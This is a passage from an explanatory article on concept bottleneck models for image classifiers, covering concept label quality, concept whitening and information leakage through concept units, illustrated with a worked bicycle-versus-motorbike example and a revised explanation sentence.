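The words "it has" are harder to support. Bogani and colleagues point out that CUB, the bird dataset usually used for these models, assigns concepts to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled "striped breast". A unit trained on such labels may infer the striped breast from the species, and the sentence would then have the reasoning backwards. Bogani and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by choosing pictures that clearly showed all six concepts and checking the labels by hand.

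Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, removes the correlations between a layer's units and gives them equal variance. It then rotates the axes so that each chosen axis responds as strongly as possible to example pictures of one concept. Bau and colleagues' random rotation, by contrast, made the axes match concepts less well. In concept whitening, the axes without an assigned concept still contribute to the class score, so an explanation can still leave out an important reason.

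### When the names carry extra information

A unit called "wheels" can also transmit things that have nothing to do with wheels, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a bottleneck has only this concept and has to distinguish bicycles from motorbikes. Both have wheels, so correct concept labels are useless for the task. But if training encoder and predictor together leads the unit to output 0.95 for bicycles and 0.85 for motorbikes, the predictor can compute

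$$\text{bicycle score} - \text{motorbike score} = 40 \times (\text{wheels} - 0.9),$$

which is 2 for bicycles and −2 for motorbikes. The model then gives the right class a probability of 88%. The concept is also perfectly accurate, since 0.95 and 0.85 both round to "present". The explanation would be "this is a bicycle because it has wheels", although the real reason is whatever made the encoder output 0.95 instead of 0.85.

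*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage precisely. A unit leaks when its output $\hat C_i$ carries more information about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

With equally many bicycles and motorbikes, the true concept in the example carries no information about the class, while the unit's output carries one bit, which is enough to tell the two classes apart. The same work also counts unlabelled units that bypass the named ones as a source of leakage, but these are at least easy to notice because an explanation can include their share of the score.

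Good concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict that a person is male. The paper proposes measuring leakage by comparing how well the learned concepts predict the class with how well the true concepts do.

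*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more drastic test. It gives each training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image and retrains the model. The labels no longer describe the image, so a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance, or 10% on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage. The label-free bottleneck, the design whose explanations can include "NOT a rosy breast", leaked strongly because its predictor gets class information from the exact concept values.

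Rounding is a partial remedy, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses as "hard concept bottlenecks". If the wheel unit can output only 0 or 1, it gives the same value for a bicycle and a motorbike, so the predictor can't use it to tell them apart. The encoder could still pass on the difference by outputting 0 for motorbikes, but anyone who checked the concepts would see the error. Rounding would also limit leakage after concept whitening, because its axes have continuous values too.

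The drawback is that the model may do worse or need more concepts. In the bicycle example, it would need the concept "pedals" or "engine" to replace the leaked information, and the sentence would then give a better reason.

### A version that the evidence supports

For the ordinary classifier in the running example, "two" has to go, because nothing counted the wheels. "It has" becomes a statement about the unit, and "because" becomes "partly because". The wheel unit supplied 2.70 of the 6.90 points that counted towards "bicycle", or about 39%. The choice over the motorbike needs its own sentence, even though no one can name the main reason for it. Provided that the label "wheel" has held up on new images, the explanation could read:

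> The network classified this photograph as a bicycle partly because a unit that usually responds to wheels was active. That unit supplied about 39% of the support for "bicycle" but little of the evidence against "motorbike", most of which came from a unit without a name.
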